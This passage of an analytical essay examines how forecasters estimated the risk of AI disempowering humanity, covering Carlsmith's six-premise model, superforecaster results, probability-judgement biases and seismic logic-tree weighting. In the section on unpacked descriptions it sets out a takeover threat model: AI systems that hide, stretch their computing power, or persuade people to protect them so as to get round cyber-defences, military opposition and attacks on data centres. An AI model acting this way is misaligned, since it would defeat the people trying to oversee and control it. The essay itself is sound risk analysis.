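Aschenbrenner's form has a problem that checking the arithmetic would not reveal. He accepted Carlsmith's 40% on Alignment Difficulty, but added that nearly all of it was for systems that are "subtly misaligned". He gave Disempowerment 20% and said he was mostly counting only catastrophic disempowerment. He then gave Catastrophe 50%, partly because a world run by subtly misaligned systems might not be so bad. If the 20% already leaves out the harmless cases, Catastrophe is true almost by definition, and he has discounted for those cases twice. Without the second discount, his total would be about 1% instead of 0.5%. He noticed the difficulty and remarked that his views fitted Carlsmith's framework less and less well towards the end.

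Garfinkel gave Alignment Difficulty 15%, assuming that misalignment counts only above some minimum level of seriousness. His 15% and Aschenbrenner's 40% are therefore estimates of different things, and some of their apparent disagreement may be about what "misalignment" means.

Garfinkel also found it hard to judge Power-Seeking and Disempowerment separately. A trillion dollars of damage could come from a financial crash, a laboratory leak, a bad economic policy or a war, and the AI systems would be much more frightening in some of these cases than in others. He would have preferred to skip the premise about damage and estimate disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that the premise was ambiguous. A reader in the comments had solved the same problem by merging the last three premises into one, because splitting them "didn't help my intuitions".

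The reviewers weren't independent of Carlsmith, either. The form showed them his six numbers and his 5% total just before they gave their own totals, and Aschenbrenner adopted three of the six numbers. People's estimates tend to move towards numbers they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring.

The table has another sign that reviewers may not have fully conditioned on the earlier stages. The five reviewers who put Alignment Difficulty at 65% or more gave Disempowerment an average of 76%, while the other four gave it an average of 25%. Yet everyone was supposed to estimate Disempowerment assuming that alignment had proved difficult and AI systems had already done enormous damage. Reviewers who doubted all this would have to assume that they had been wrong several times in a row and the pessimists had been right, so one would expect the two averages to be closer together.

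Assuming that these events happen needn't close the gap entirely. Aschenbrenner thinks rival AI systems, each with its own owners, would keep a rogue one in check, and he could hold this view however hard alignment is. Still, the gap is what we would expect to see if the doubters had stayed generally optimistic while assuming events that should have made them less so.

### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to run a larger test. The reviewers were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Twenty-one of them, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, answered the questions alone in September 2022. Other superforecasters then joined them on a shared platform, where they could challenge one another and revise their answers. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023 and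 took the median of everyone's latest forecast.

| Medians | Possibility | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | Power-Seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product of the medians | Median total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2022 | 67.5% | 85% | 50% | 30% | 13.5% | 76.5% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| May 2023 | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |

In the final round, the superforecasters' medians for the first three stages multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%. They thought it more likely than he did that people would face a hard alignment problem, but they expected people to cope. Carlsmith didn't lower his estimate much in response. He was least inclined to defer to them on Catastrophe, where the question is largely moral and a good forecasting record may not help much.

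The final median total is about five times the product of the medians, but this doesn't show the multiple-stage fallacy, because in the first round the product is about three times the total. By the same reasoning, the first round would prove that multiplying makes people too pessimistic.

Neither gap proves anything about any individual, because the median at each stage may come from a different person. Suppose three people are all coherent, so each person's total is the product of their two stage numbers. Carla gives the stages 20% and 80%, and Dmitri gives them 80% and 20%, so both have a total of 16%. Elif gives each stage 30%, for a total of 9%. The median is 30% at each stage, so the product of the medians is 9%, but the median total is 16%. If Elif had given each stage 70% instead, the product of the medians would have been 49%, and the median total would still have been 16%.

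A proper test is to multiply each person's own numbers and compare the product with the total they gave, which is possible for the first round. Thirteen of the 21 superforecasters gave a total that matches their product or comes very close. A fourteenth wrote "Less than 1%", which is consistent with their product of 0.01%. Two gave totals that differ moderately from their products, one higher (5% against 2.8%) and one lower (12% against 16%). Three can't be checked properly, because one left a premise blank, one gave "20% or around 0%" as a total, and one answered every question twice under two definitions, so only the averages appear.

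The remaining two forecasters gave badly inconsistent numbers. One gave stage probabilities that multiply to 0.007% but a total of 5%, and the other gave probabilities that multiply to 0.4% but a total of 15%. The 15% total also exceeds that forecaster's 10% for Catastrophe, although a product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor. Both forecasters' totals are identical to their numbers for Disempowerment. Perhaps they thought that question asked for the overall chance of disempowerment, and forgot that it was conditional on four earlier premises. If so, two respected forecasters, both among the ten classed as AI experts, misread a question that states its conditions in capital letters.

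Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters whether multiplying the premises' probabilities gave a significantly different figure from the one they would have given directly, and if so, in which direction. Judging by their numbers, most of them seem to have either found that the two figures agreed or multiplied and kept the result. As with Lifland, we can't tell which happened from a match alone.

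The study also included questions about artificial general intelligence. The median forecaster gave a 40% chance that it would exist by 2070. If it did, the median chance of human extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential through loss of control by 2200 was 6%. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, which is higher than the 1% above, as one would expect. The 2.4% allows an extra 130 years for the catastrophe to happen and doesn't require strong incentives, a hard alignment problem or a trillion dollars of damage along the way.

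The 40% is also surprisingly far from the 80% for Possibility, though again both can be right. Possibility requires only that people *could* build affordable systems that beat the best humans at some important tasks, while the 40% requires general intelligence that actually exists. Carlsmith accepts that the two are compatible but wonders whether the difference in definitions can justify such a large gap. By the end of 2026 AI systems were proving famous mathematical conjectures and breaking into hardened computer networks unaided, so the 80% now looks like the better estimate.

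### Missing branches

Psychologists have studied the same kinds of judgement on topics where they can control what people see. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a fault tree for a car that fails to start. A fault tree is a diagram that works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. This one had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated the share of failures that belonged on each branch and put about 8% on the last one.

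Other participants saw the tree with three of the named branches removed, so the causes on those branches belonged under "all other problems". Based on the answers of people who had seen the full tree, that category's share should have risen to 47%, but it rose only to 14%. With a different three branches removed, participants gave it 23% instead of 61%. Experienced car mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing. The full-tree answers may have been wrong about cars, but the two sets of answers can't both be right.

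This bias makes a risk estimate too low when the tree lists routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith adds a percentage point or two for cases outside his premises, which corresponds to the "all other problems" branch. The participants' shares for that branch were too small by a factor of about three. If Carlsmith made the same error, he should have added three to six points, for a total of 8% to 11%. Nobody knows whether the factor carries over from car problems to AI risk. Carlsmith's error may be smaller, because he wrote his own list and spent a long time looking for exceptions to it, while the participants were handed a diagram.

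When the tree lists ways to *survive*, the bias makes the risk estimate too high. This is more reason to doubt the reply by Cappelen and colleagues that a friend is unlikely to miss a party for a reason not on the list, because people who see a list of reasons tend to feel that other reasons are unlikely, whether or not the list is complete.

### Unpacked descriptions

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it in two pieces. Tversky and Koehler (1994) built a general theory around this effect in *Support Theory*. They asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States came from various causes. Students gave natural causes 58% as a single category. When asked about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, they gave 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. Unnatural causes rose from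 32% as one category to 53% when split into three, so the separate answers for all deaths add up to 126%.

On this account, people judge the description of an event, not the event itself. A fuller description brings more cases to mind, and each case adds support. The probabilities people give to an event and to its plain denial usually add up to about 100%, so their answers to a yes-or-no question can look coherent even when the wording has changed them.

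Whether detail raises or lowers estimates of AI risk depends on which outcome is described in detail. A report that distinguishes engineered pandemics, hacked weapons, manipulated politicians and a slow economic takeover will tend to raise its readers' estimates above what they would have given for "AI catastrophe". A list of ways that people might recover control will tend to lower them. Aschenbrenner supports his 20% for Disempowerment by describing AI systems built for cyber-defence, militaries that oppose each other's AI, a navy that intercepts shipments of computer chips, and missiles aimed at data centres. Carlsmith answers with ways around most of these, such as systems that hide, make better use of the computing power they have, or persuade people to protect them. People who read only Aschenbrenner's side will probably give a different number from people who read only Carlsmith's.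 Part of the difference may come from what they learned, since a good list contains information. The psychological effect is the part that would remain even if they already knew everything on the list.

Unpacking a category doesn't always raise its estimate. *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking* (Sloman and colleagues, 2004) reports that people give a category a lower estimate when the question mentions only unusual members of it. For example, asking about death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis "or any other disease" draws attention to causes that seem rare. A list of ways to survive that names only divine intervention and a stalemate between rival AI systems may lower estimates of survival in the same way.

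### The number of boxes

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argued that part of the fault-tree result has a simpler cause. People start by dividing the probability equally among the options offered, then adjust too little for what they know. The starting point for each branch is about 14% with seven branches and 25% with four. In five studies, dividing the same possibilities differently changed people's answers. Knowledge of the subject reduced the effect, but leading decision analysts, whose work involves asking people for probabilities, were also susceptible.

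Each stage offers two options, so each number starts at 50%. This would explain the preference for middling numbers described in the previous section. But a direct question about whether catastrophe will happen also offers two options, so its answer starts at 50% too. People who compare the product of the stage numbers with a direct estimate often treat the direct estimate as what they really think, but it may be just as distorted.

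A cautious forecaster writes 85% where 95% is right, and moves every number towards 50% in the same proportion. In the table below, six equally likely stages combine to give the correct total, and the forecaster estimates the total both stage by stage and directly.

| Correct total | Correct number for each stage | Forecaster's product | Forecaster's direct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 61% | 3.9% | 15% |
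| 77% | 96% | 39% | 71% |

The product is well below the direct answer in both rows. When the correct total is 5%, the product is close to it and the direct answer is three times too high. When the correct total is 77%, the direct answer is close and the product is about half of what it should be. So a gap like Kokotajlo's or Garfinkel's is what this bias would produce whether the true risk is high or low, and which figure to trust depends on the very thing in dispute. (The pull is surely weaker for very small probabilities. Superforecasters who answered 1% had not stopped anywhere near 50%.)

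The starting point depends on which options the form lists. If a form asked people to divide 100% among catastrophe from misaligned AI, catastrophe from misuse, some other catastrophe and no catastrophe, an even split would put misaligned AI at 25%. If it listed six ways of surviving and one way of dying, an even split would put the risk at 14%.

An older experiment gives another reason to distrust direct answers about long conjunctions. Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) offered people bets on drawing coloured marbles. One bet paid if a single draw from a half-red bag was red, a 50% chance. Another paid only if seven draws in a row were red, from a bag that was 90% red, with the marble put back after each draw. That bet had a 0.9⁷, or 48%, chance of winning, but most people preferred it to the 50% bet. They seem to have started from 90% and not come down far enough. They made the opposite mistake with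 a bet on getting *at least one* red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red. Most people preferred the 50% bet, although this one had a 52% chance of winning.

People who judge a conjunction as a whole therefore tend to overestimate its probability. For Carlsmith's six premises, this would raise a direct estimate of the risk but not the product of the premises' probabilities. This supports his defence of splitting claims in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. But in arguments where any one of many failures is fatal, people who judge the risk as a whole will tend to put it too low.

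Direct estimates of very unlikely events can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest held in 2022, included a survey of the general public. The median estimate of an existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question asked for odds instead of a percentage and gave different examples. Those two figures can't both express what the public believes. Forecasters with more practice are presumably more consistent, but the result is a reason not to treat anyone's unaided estimate as the standard that a product of stage numbers has to meet.

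### Does splitting a question improve the answer?

Multiplying estimates of the stages could still be more accurate than guessing the whole directly, even if both methods are biased. Researchers have compared the two mostly for quantities, such as the number of packs of cigarettes a country smokes in a year, where the estimator can start from the population and multiply. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed two earlier studies and found that splitting the estimate into parts helped on nine problems whose answers were extreme and very uncertain, but not on six others. In their own experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Splitting again improved accuracy for extreme and uncertain quantities, and often reduced it for the rest.

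The risk from AI is very uncertain, and the products in the reviewers' table differ by a factor of about two million. But splitting an estimate into parts helps with large quantities because people know the parts better than the whole, and because an overestimate of one part tends to cancel an underestimate of another. Someone who has no idea how many cigarettes people in a country smoke may have a fair idea of its population. Nobody has a similarly good idea of the chance that AI systems disempower humanity after causing a trillion dollars of damage, which is arguably harder to picture than the outcome as a whole. And if people fail to condition properly at every stage, their errors all go in the same direction and can't cancel.

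One LessWrong commenter took this worry much too far, concluding that a six-stage estimate is severely too low at least nine times in ten. The commenter supposed that the chance of not underestimating a stage falls as the conditions accumulate, from 90% at the first stage through 80%, 70%, 60% and 55% to 50% at the sixth, and multiplied these to get 8%. But this counts an estimate as a failure if even one stage is slightly low, although another stage may be too high by more. The commenter also multiplied six guessed probabilities to argue against trusting such products.

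Other results are less favourable to splitting. In *Divide and Conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993), people gave ranges for unknown quantities both directly and by parts. Working by parts made their answers neither more accurate nor better calibrated. (Ranges are well calibrated if they contain the true value as often as the person giving them expects.) This test is closer to what a risk analyst does, because it measures how well people know the limits of their knowledge, but it still uses quantities that someone can look up.

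More recent work has used AI models as the forecasters, because they can answer the same question under dozens of different instructions. Schoenegger, Jones, Tetlock and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on four models that are now well out of date. Most prompts barely changed accuracy. Mentioning base rates (how often similar things have happened before) helped slightly, while encouraging explicit Bayesian reasoning in steps made the forecasts noticeably worse. Updating one probability in steps requires the same skill as multiplying six probabilities, keeping each number conditional on everything that came before it, although the two tasks are different.

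All these comparisons depend on questions with known answers. For a catastrophe by 2070, only the early stages can be scored soon. One of these is Possibility, which the superforecasters raised from 67.5% to 80% between September 2022 and May 2023, after ChatGPT's release but before most of the progress that followed. They lowered Disempowerment from 13.5% to 5% over the same period, but no events in those months tested that estimate.

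## What do the weights on a seismic logic tree mean?

Seismologists also have trouble checking their forecasts, though less than AI-risk forecasters do. A full test of an earthquake model would take thousands of years of data, but written records often cover only a few centuries. Several rival models usually pass the tests that are possible, so seismologists put them on a logic tree and give each a weight. According to OpenQuake's manual, they have been arguing since 2005 about what the weights mean.

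### From faults to a hazard curve

Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates how often the ground at a particular place will shake harder than a given level. The earthquake engineer Brendon Bradley traces it to papers by Cornell and Esteva from 1968 and 1969. In 1970, Mexico became the first country with national hazard maps based directly on the method.

Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis considers all the possible earthquakes and how often each kind happens. Engineers can't simply design for the worst possible earthquake because, as Baker (2015) explains in *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, a larger earthquake than the one they pick is always plausible, and so is stronger shaking from an earthquake of the same size.

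The analyst first lists the faults and zones that could produce a damaging earthquake near the site. For each one, the analyst estimates how often earthquakes of each magnitude occur and how far from the site they will be. In a typical region, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. A ground-motion model, which is a formula fitted to recordings of past earthquakes, then converts magnitude and distance into shaking at the site. It gives a range of values with a probability for each, because similar earthquakes can produce very different shaking at similar distances. In the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, one standard measure of shaking ranged from 0.15g to more than 1g at stations between 1 and 3 km from the fault, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

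Baker gives the example of a site with two faults. Fault A is 10 km away and produces only magnitude 6.5 earthquakes, once a century on average. Fault B is 20 km away and produces only magnitude 7.5 earthquakes, once every 500 years.

| | Earthquakes per year | Chance that an earthquake causes more than 0.376g | Yearly rate above 0.376g | Chance that an earthquake causes more than 1g | Yearly rate above 1g |
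| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault A | 0.01 | 50% | 0.0050 | 4.3% | 0.00043 |
| Fault B | 0.002 | 76% | 0.0015 | 15.8% | 0.00032 |
| Both faults | 0.012 | | 0.0065 | | 0.00075 |

Each rate is the number of earthquakes per year multiplied by the chance that a given earthquake shakes the site that hard. Together, the two faults shake the site at more than 0.376g about once in 150 years and at more than 1g about once in 1,300 years.

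Repeating the calculation for many levels of shaking gives the hazard curve, a graph of how often per year the shaking exceeds each level. For rare events, this yearly rate is almost the same as the yearly chance. Engineers use the curve to choose how much shaking a building must withstand. A common choice is the level with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or about once in 475 years on average.

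Up to this point the calculation works like an event tree. A fault either ruptures or doesn't, and the shaking either exceeds the level or doesn't. The numbers are conditional probabilities, as the chain rule requires, and instruments can record the events they describe.

### Putting rival models on a tree

Baker's figures all depend on one ground-motion model from 1979, which he calls obsolete but uses because it is simple enough to calculate by hand. A different model would give a different hazard curve. Uncertainty about which model to use is epistemic, and the logic tree represents it.

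Suppose two models disagree about the yearly chance of damaging shaking at some site. Model A gives 1% and model B gives 3%. The analyst gives A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4, and calculates

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.8%.

Seismologists call this weighted average the mean hazard. Neither model gives 1.8%.

Real trees have more forks. In *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva build a small tree for two Italian cities, with five models of how often earthquakes happen and three ground-motion models. The tree has 15 complete paths, and the weight of each path is the product of the weights along it. A path that combines an earthquake model weighted 0.3 with a ground-motion model weighted 0.5 has a weight of 0.15. For California, they use results from a much larger tree, which gives 7,200 estimates for a single site.

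The weights can change the calculated hazard considerably. Swapping them in the two-model tree raises the mean hazard from 1.8% to 2.2%. In *Logic tree branches' weights in the probabilistic seismic hazard analysis*, Motaghed, Eftekhari and colleagues (2023) found that, for a site in Tehran, different ways of selecting and weighting ground-motion models changed the calculated shaking by up to 50% in the range that matters for common buildings.

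The rule that permits the averaging is the law of total probability. If exactly one of the claims A and B is true, then

P(shaking) = P(A) × P(shaking | A) + P(B) × P(shaking | B).

To apply it, the analyst has to treat 0.6 as P(A), the probability of some claim A. Seismologists disagree about what that claim is.

### What is a weight the probability of?

The most obvious reading of the weight on model A is the probability that model A is true. This reading requires the branches to be mutually exclusive and exhaustive. In *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Bommer and Scherbaum (2008) doubted that real trees can meet either requirement.

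Making the models on a list mutually exclusive can make it harder to make the list exhaustive, and vice versa. Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023), in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*, point out that a short list of very different models is less likely to count the same idea twice but more likely to leave something out. They also distinguish two senses of "exhaustive". In the strong sense, the list contains every possibility, which is realistic for a single quantity, such as the largest magnitude a fault can produce, because the analyst can cover the whole range. For whole models, they find the weak sense more plausible, in which the list contains every model in the scientific literature that could reasonably apply to the site. But every model on such a list could be false. Marzocchi and colleagues say that no practitioner believes any path through the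 tree represents the true hazard. If so, the probability that any given model is true is roughly zero.

Analysts can always make the weights sum to 1, but Scherbaum and Kuehn argued in 2011 that this doesn't turn them into probabilities. Suppose an analyst scores two models 8 out of 10 each and divides each score by the total, so each model has a weight of 0.5. The analyst then replaces the first model with three versions that have slightly different settings, and each version also scores 8. All four models now have a weight of 0.25, so the three versions together have 0.75, up from the first model's 0.5, although nobody has learned anything about earthquakes. If the original 0.5 had been a probability, the three versions would have had to split it between them.

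Some real weights may start out rather like these marks. Zanetti (2023) writes in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that experts often give only a verbal judgement of how likely the models are, and that the people running the study have some choice in how to convert it into numbers. He also doubts that experts who can't give a precise probability for an earthquake can give a precise weight to a model of one. He would rather they state their confidence in various ranges. An expert might be highly confident that the yearly chance of an earthquake is below 5%, and only moderately confident that it is between 1% and 3%. This may describe the state of knowledge more accurately, but it doesn't produce a single figure for a safety calculation.

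Scherbaum and Kuehn did think a weight could be a degree of belief. They defined it, as quoted by Zanetti, as the analyst's belief that a model is "the one that should be used". There can be exactly one such model even if all of them are false. But which model should be used depends on the purpose. An engineer might think that a nuclear power station calls for the more pessimistic of two models, even though they think it probably exaggerates the danger. The engineer's weights would then partly reflect caution, so the weighted average of the models' probabilities wouldn't be the engineer's credence that the ground will shake.

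According to Zanetti and colleagues, Bommer proposed in 2012 that a weight expresses belief that a model is the best one available. This is closer to a claim about the world, but the best available model may not be on the tree. If the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a rejected model is better than all the others, the weights of the remaining models should sum to 0.9.

Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, avoids this by comparing only the models under consideration. He accepts that models are never true but says that some are better than others. A weight is then the probability that a model is the best of those considered, and exactly one branch must be the best. Baker's textbook similarly describes a weight as a degree of belief that a branch is the best model for the real world.

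The 2023 proposal by Motaghed and colleagues starts from the standard theories of probability. They rule out the classical theory, which gives equal probability to equally possible cases, and the frequency theory, which identifies probability with how often something happens. They recommend combining the inter-subjective theory, which treats a probability as a degree of belief shared by a group, with the propensity theory, which treats it as a physical tendency to produce some result. A shared belief is a reasonable description of what a panel of experts produces. It is harder to see how a propensity could help interpret the weights, because a formula for ground motion has no physical tendency to be correct in the way that a fault may have a physical tendency to rupture.

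### Can the best model still be wrong?

Musson's definition satisfies the probability axioms. In the two-model tree, "A is better" and "B is better" can't both be true, and one of them must be true unless there is an exact tie. So 0.6 and 0.4 can be probabilities, and the objection that no model is true no longer applies.

It doesn't follow that the 1.8% is a probability of shaking. With Musson's claims in place, the law of total probability becomes

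P(shaking) = 0.6 × P(shaking | A is better) + 0.4 × P(shaking | B is better).

The analyst has used 1% and 3% as the two conditional probabilities. But 1% is model A's output. For it to also be the probability of shaking given that A is the better model, A's figure must be right, at least on average, in the cases where A is better than B. It may not be, because A can be better than B and still be badly wrong.

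The 1.8% could be far off if "better" means closer to the true yearly chance. A is then better if the true chance is below 2%, and B is better if it is above 2%, so the weights give only a 60% probability that the true chance is below 2% and a 40% probability that it is above. The overall chance of shaking is lowest, at about 0.8%, if the true chance is zero whenever A is better and barely above 2% whenever B is better. It is highest, at about 41.2%, if the true chance is just below 2% whenever A is better and 100% whenever B is better.

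No seismologist would believe either extreme, but a much milder error still matters. Suppose A is exactly right whenever it is better, but when B is better the true chance is equally likely to be 3% or 6%. The average when B is better is then 4.5%, so the overall chance is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 4.5% = 2.4%, a third higher than the tree's answer.

If a tree has only one branch, its model gets a weight of 1 however poor it is, because it is certain to be the best of those considered. Musson himself observes that an analyst may be uncertain but have no way to express it. When a second model appears and the results spread out, he says, the uncertainty hasn't necessarily grown, since the analyst may only have gained a way to express it. That seems right, but it also means that a narrow spread of results may show only that few people have built models.

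Which model is best also depends on what it is used to estimate. Grandori and colleagues, whom Zanetti and colleagues quote, found in 1998 that one model may be more reliable for the shaking expected once in 50 years and another for the shaking expected once in 475 years. So a single weight for each model can't be the probability that it is best along the whole hazard curve. The analyst would need different weights for different levels of shaking, but seismologists normally attach one weight to the whole branch.

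A tree with several forks poses a further difficulty, because combining the best model from each fork doesn't always give the best final answer. Suppose a fault really has one earthquake per 100 years, and half of them cause damaging shaking, so the true rate of damaging shaking is 0.5% a year. The better earthquake model gives 1.2 per 100 years and the better ground-motion model gives 60%, which multiply to 0.72% a year. The worse models give 2 per 100 years and 25%, which multiply to the true 0.5% because their errors cancel. So on Musson's reading, the product of two weights can be the probability that both models are the best of their kind, but not the probability that the path's final answer is the best.

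Adding branches can reduce the error. If the models on a tree gave every figure from 0.1% to 10% in small steps, and the truth lay in that range, the closest model would be nearly right and its output could stand in for the conditional probability. But the models would then have to cover the whole range of plausible answers, so much of the earlier requirement for an exhaustive list would remain. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns in its guidance that the ranges on these trees tend to be too narrow, both because people underestimate what they don't know and because published models may not span all the possibilities.

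Unlike a seismologist who takes a figure straight from a formula, someone building a logic tree for AI risk can choose numbers that allow for cases neither branch describes exactly. In the earlier tree for Disempowerment, the branches were gradual and rapid growth in AI capabilities, and the chances of disempowerment were 30% and 70%. Real growth may not fit either description, but the forecaster can ask which will turn out to be closer. The first number can then be the chance of disempowerment given that "gradual" is closer, allowing for all the ways growth could meet that condition, however strange. If the second number is set the same way for "rapid", the average of the two is a real probability.

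### The mean or the percentiles?

The argument about weights developed alongside a practical one about whether to report the mean hazard or a percentile. In 2005 the journal *Earthquake Spectra* published papers on both sides. "The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard", by McGuire, Cornell and Toro, argues that the mean is always preferable if a decision requires a single figure. They said it fits modern interpretations of probability and the way people already set safety goals and compare costs with benefits. Musson agreed in "Against Fractiles" (a fractile is a percentile expressed as a fraction), while Abrahamson and Bommer favoured percentiles.

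To find a percentile, the analyst sorts the branches from the lowest result to the highest and adds up the weights until they reach the chosen share. In the two-model tree, the 1% branch comes first and has 60% of the weight, so the median is 1%. The 85th percentile, a common choice, is 3%.

The mean is attractive for cost-benefit analysis. If damaging shaking would cost $100 million, the expected loss is $1 million a year on model A and $3 million on model B. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the mean is $1.8 million a year, but an owner who used the median would plan for only $1 million. A small change in the weights can also make the median jump. If they change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the median annual probability rises from 1% to 3%, while the mean rises only from 1.98% to 2.02%.

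However, the mean is sensitive to extreme branches. If a third model that gives a 50% yearly chance is added and takes 0.02 of B's weight, the mean rises from 1.8% to 2.7% while the median stays at 1%. The increase is justified if the 0.02 means there is a 2% chance that shaking is that frequent, but it is meaningless if the analyst included the model only as a courtesy to its developer. The NRC tells study teams not to give low weights to models they consider indefensible, partly because doing so can distort the results.

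Marzocchi and colleagues object to the mean hazard for a different reason. In their example, Tim has two biased coins, which land heads 40% and 30% of the time, and Tom has three, which land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. Someone chooses Tim or Tom at random, then one of his coins at random. The chance of heads is 54%. If a new random choice comes before every toss, 54% of the tosses will be heads in the long run. But if the same unknown coin is used for every toss, the long-run share will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, not 54%. An earthquake site is like the second case, since the same faults are there every year. Marzocchi and colleagues conclude that the mean hazard is not the true hazard, and that there is no more reason to use it than the median to represent the whole set of results.

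They are right about the long-run frequency. But in both cases, 0.54 is still the correct probability to use when betting on the first toss. The two cases differ only when someone combines several tosses. In the two-model tree, the chance of at least one damaging shake in 50 years is 39.5% if A is right and 78.2% if B is right, for a weighted average of 55%. Someone who treats the mean hazard of 1.8% as the known rate for every year gets 60%, which is too high because the same unknown fact, whether A or B is right, affects all 50 years.

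Permanent loss of human control can happen only once, so a forecaster estimating its probability by 2070 is like someone betting on a single toss. The forecaster should calculate the risk by 2070 on each branch, then average those totals. Averaging the yearly risks first would give the wrong answer, for the same reason as in the earthquake example.

Another advantage of the mean is that it depends less than percentiles do on how a seismologist classifies uncertainty, as the US National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* (1997) explains. In the eastern United States, a seismologist can model earthquakes as striking at random across a whole region, or as coming from particular faults whose number and positions are unknown. The mean hazard is about the same either way. But the second model treats much more of the uncertainty as epistemic, so the results on its branches spread much further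 apart and all the percentiles change. A decision based on a percentile therefore depends on a largely arbitrary choice about how to describe the same ignorance. The review panel compares this to a coin toss. A sensible person will accept the same bet just before the toss as just after it, while the coin is still covered, even though the uncertainty has changed from aleatory to epistemic.

Bates's conclusion that AI risk is more likely than not below 3% has the same weakness, because it depends on the median of the simulated runs.

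The choice of figure reflects two views of what a weight is. Those who report only the mean treat a weight as a probability and use it only to calculate that mean. Marzocchi and colleagues prefer the other view, in which the branches are a sample of the estimates that reasonable models could give, and the weight of an individual model "no longer has a specific probabilistic meaning". On this view, the percentiles show how widely informed estimates differ and roughly where the true hazard should lie.

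The second view also has a gap, because readers will naturally take an 85th percentile of 3% to mean an 85% chance that the true hazard is 3% or less. The two-model tree doesn't support that. On Musson's reading there is a 40% chance that B is better, and in all of those cases the true hazard could be above 3%. If the weights aren't probabilities, the percentile means only that branches with at least 85% of the weight give 3% or less. Grandori and colleagues rejected the idea of a sample, because both the spread and the average depend on which models somebody chose to include.

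Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues note in *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies* that many studies publish the mean, the median and several percentiles together rather than choosing one. For a single summary figure, nearly everyone uses the mean.

People who agree to use the mean still have to decide what to average. Suppose engineers want the level of shaking that has a 0.2% chance of being exceeded each year. The level is 0.2g in model A and 0.6g in model B, so with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 the average level is 0.36g. The engineers can instead average the two models' chances at each level and find where that average falls to 0.2%. If each model's chance is inversely proportional to the square of the shaking level, this happens at 0.41g. The average chance of exceeding 0.36g is then about 0.26%.

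Bommer and Scherbaum suggest that the first method may be more rational, given how engineers use the results. But if the weights are probabilities, only the second method gives a level with a 0.2% chance. The first makes more sense if a weight is how much a model should influence the design.

The National Academies' panel describes a case in which the present mean is not enough to decide by. Suppose a regulator requires the yearly chance of damaging shaking at a plant to stay below 2%. At one site, everyone accepts a well-tested model that gives 1.8%. At another, 1.8% is the weighted average of A and B, and researchers expect to find out within ten years which is right. The second site's figure then has a 40% chance of rising to 3%, which would force its owner to strengthen a finished building at great expense. If the figure falls to 1%, the owner saves very little. The second owner therefore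 has a reason to build more strongly now, although the two sites have the same mean hazard.

In this case the 0.4 is the probability of a definite future event, that research will come to favour B. Carlsmith similarly preferred to assign a credence to the view he would reach after half a year of thinking. The panel warns, however, that using present opinions this way assumes new evidence will prove one of today's experts right, and it may not.

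## How do seismic studies handle overlapping and correlated branches?

Seismologists often build a logic tree from ground-motion models published by different teams, giving each model its own branch. The teams mostly work from the same earthquake recordings, so five branches may represent far fewer than five independent opinions. For example, five of the leading models for California come from a single project, NGA-West2, whose teams shared a database and discussed their work with one another. Douglas's *Capturing geographically-varying uncertainty in earthquake ground motion models* reports doubts that a tree made from these five would cover the real uncertainty about future shaking.

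Near-copies take more than their share of the weight, as in the earlier example of three versions of one model. They also make the branches agree too closely, which lowers the mean hazard as well as narrowing the range of results. Douglas gives an approximate formula for this, due to Toro. For shaking of a given rarity,

mean shaking / median shaking ≈ exp(0.5 × k × σ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the models' predictions in natural logarithms, and k is the steepness of the hazard curve, usually between 1 and 4. When k is 3, a σ of 0.23 puts the mean 8% above the median, and a σ of 0.69 puts it 105% above. The mean rises with the spread because the curve is steep. A branch with stronger shaking adds more to the yearly chance of damage than an equally distant branch with weaker shaking takes away.

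Douglas worked backwards from published results to estimate σ at Mühleberg, the site of a Swiss nuclear power station. The estimate was 0.41 for a detailed study of the site but only 0.18 for the 2013 European hazard model. Douglas thinks the European figure was too low, because a continental study has less local information and should therefore be more uncertain.

### One model, scaled up and down

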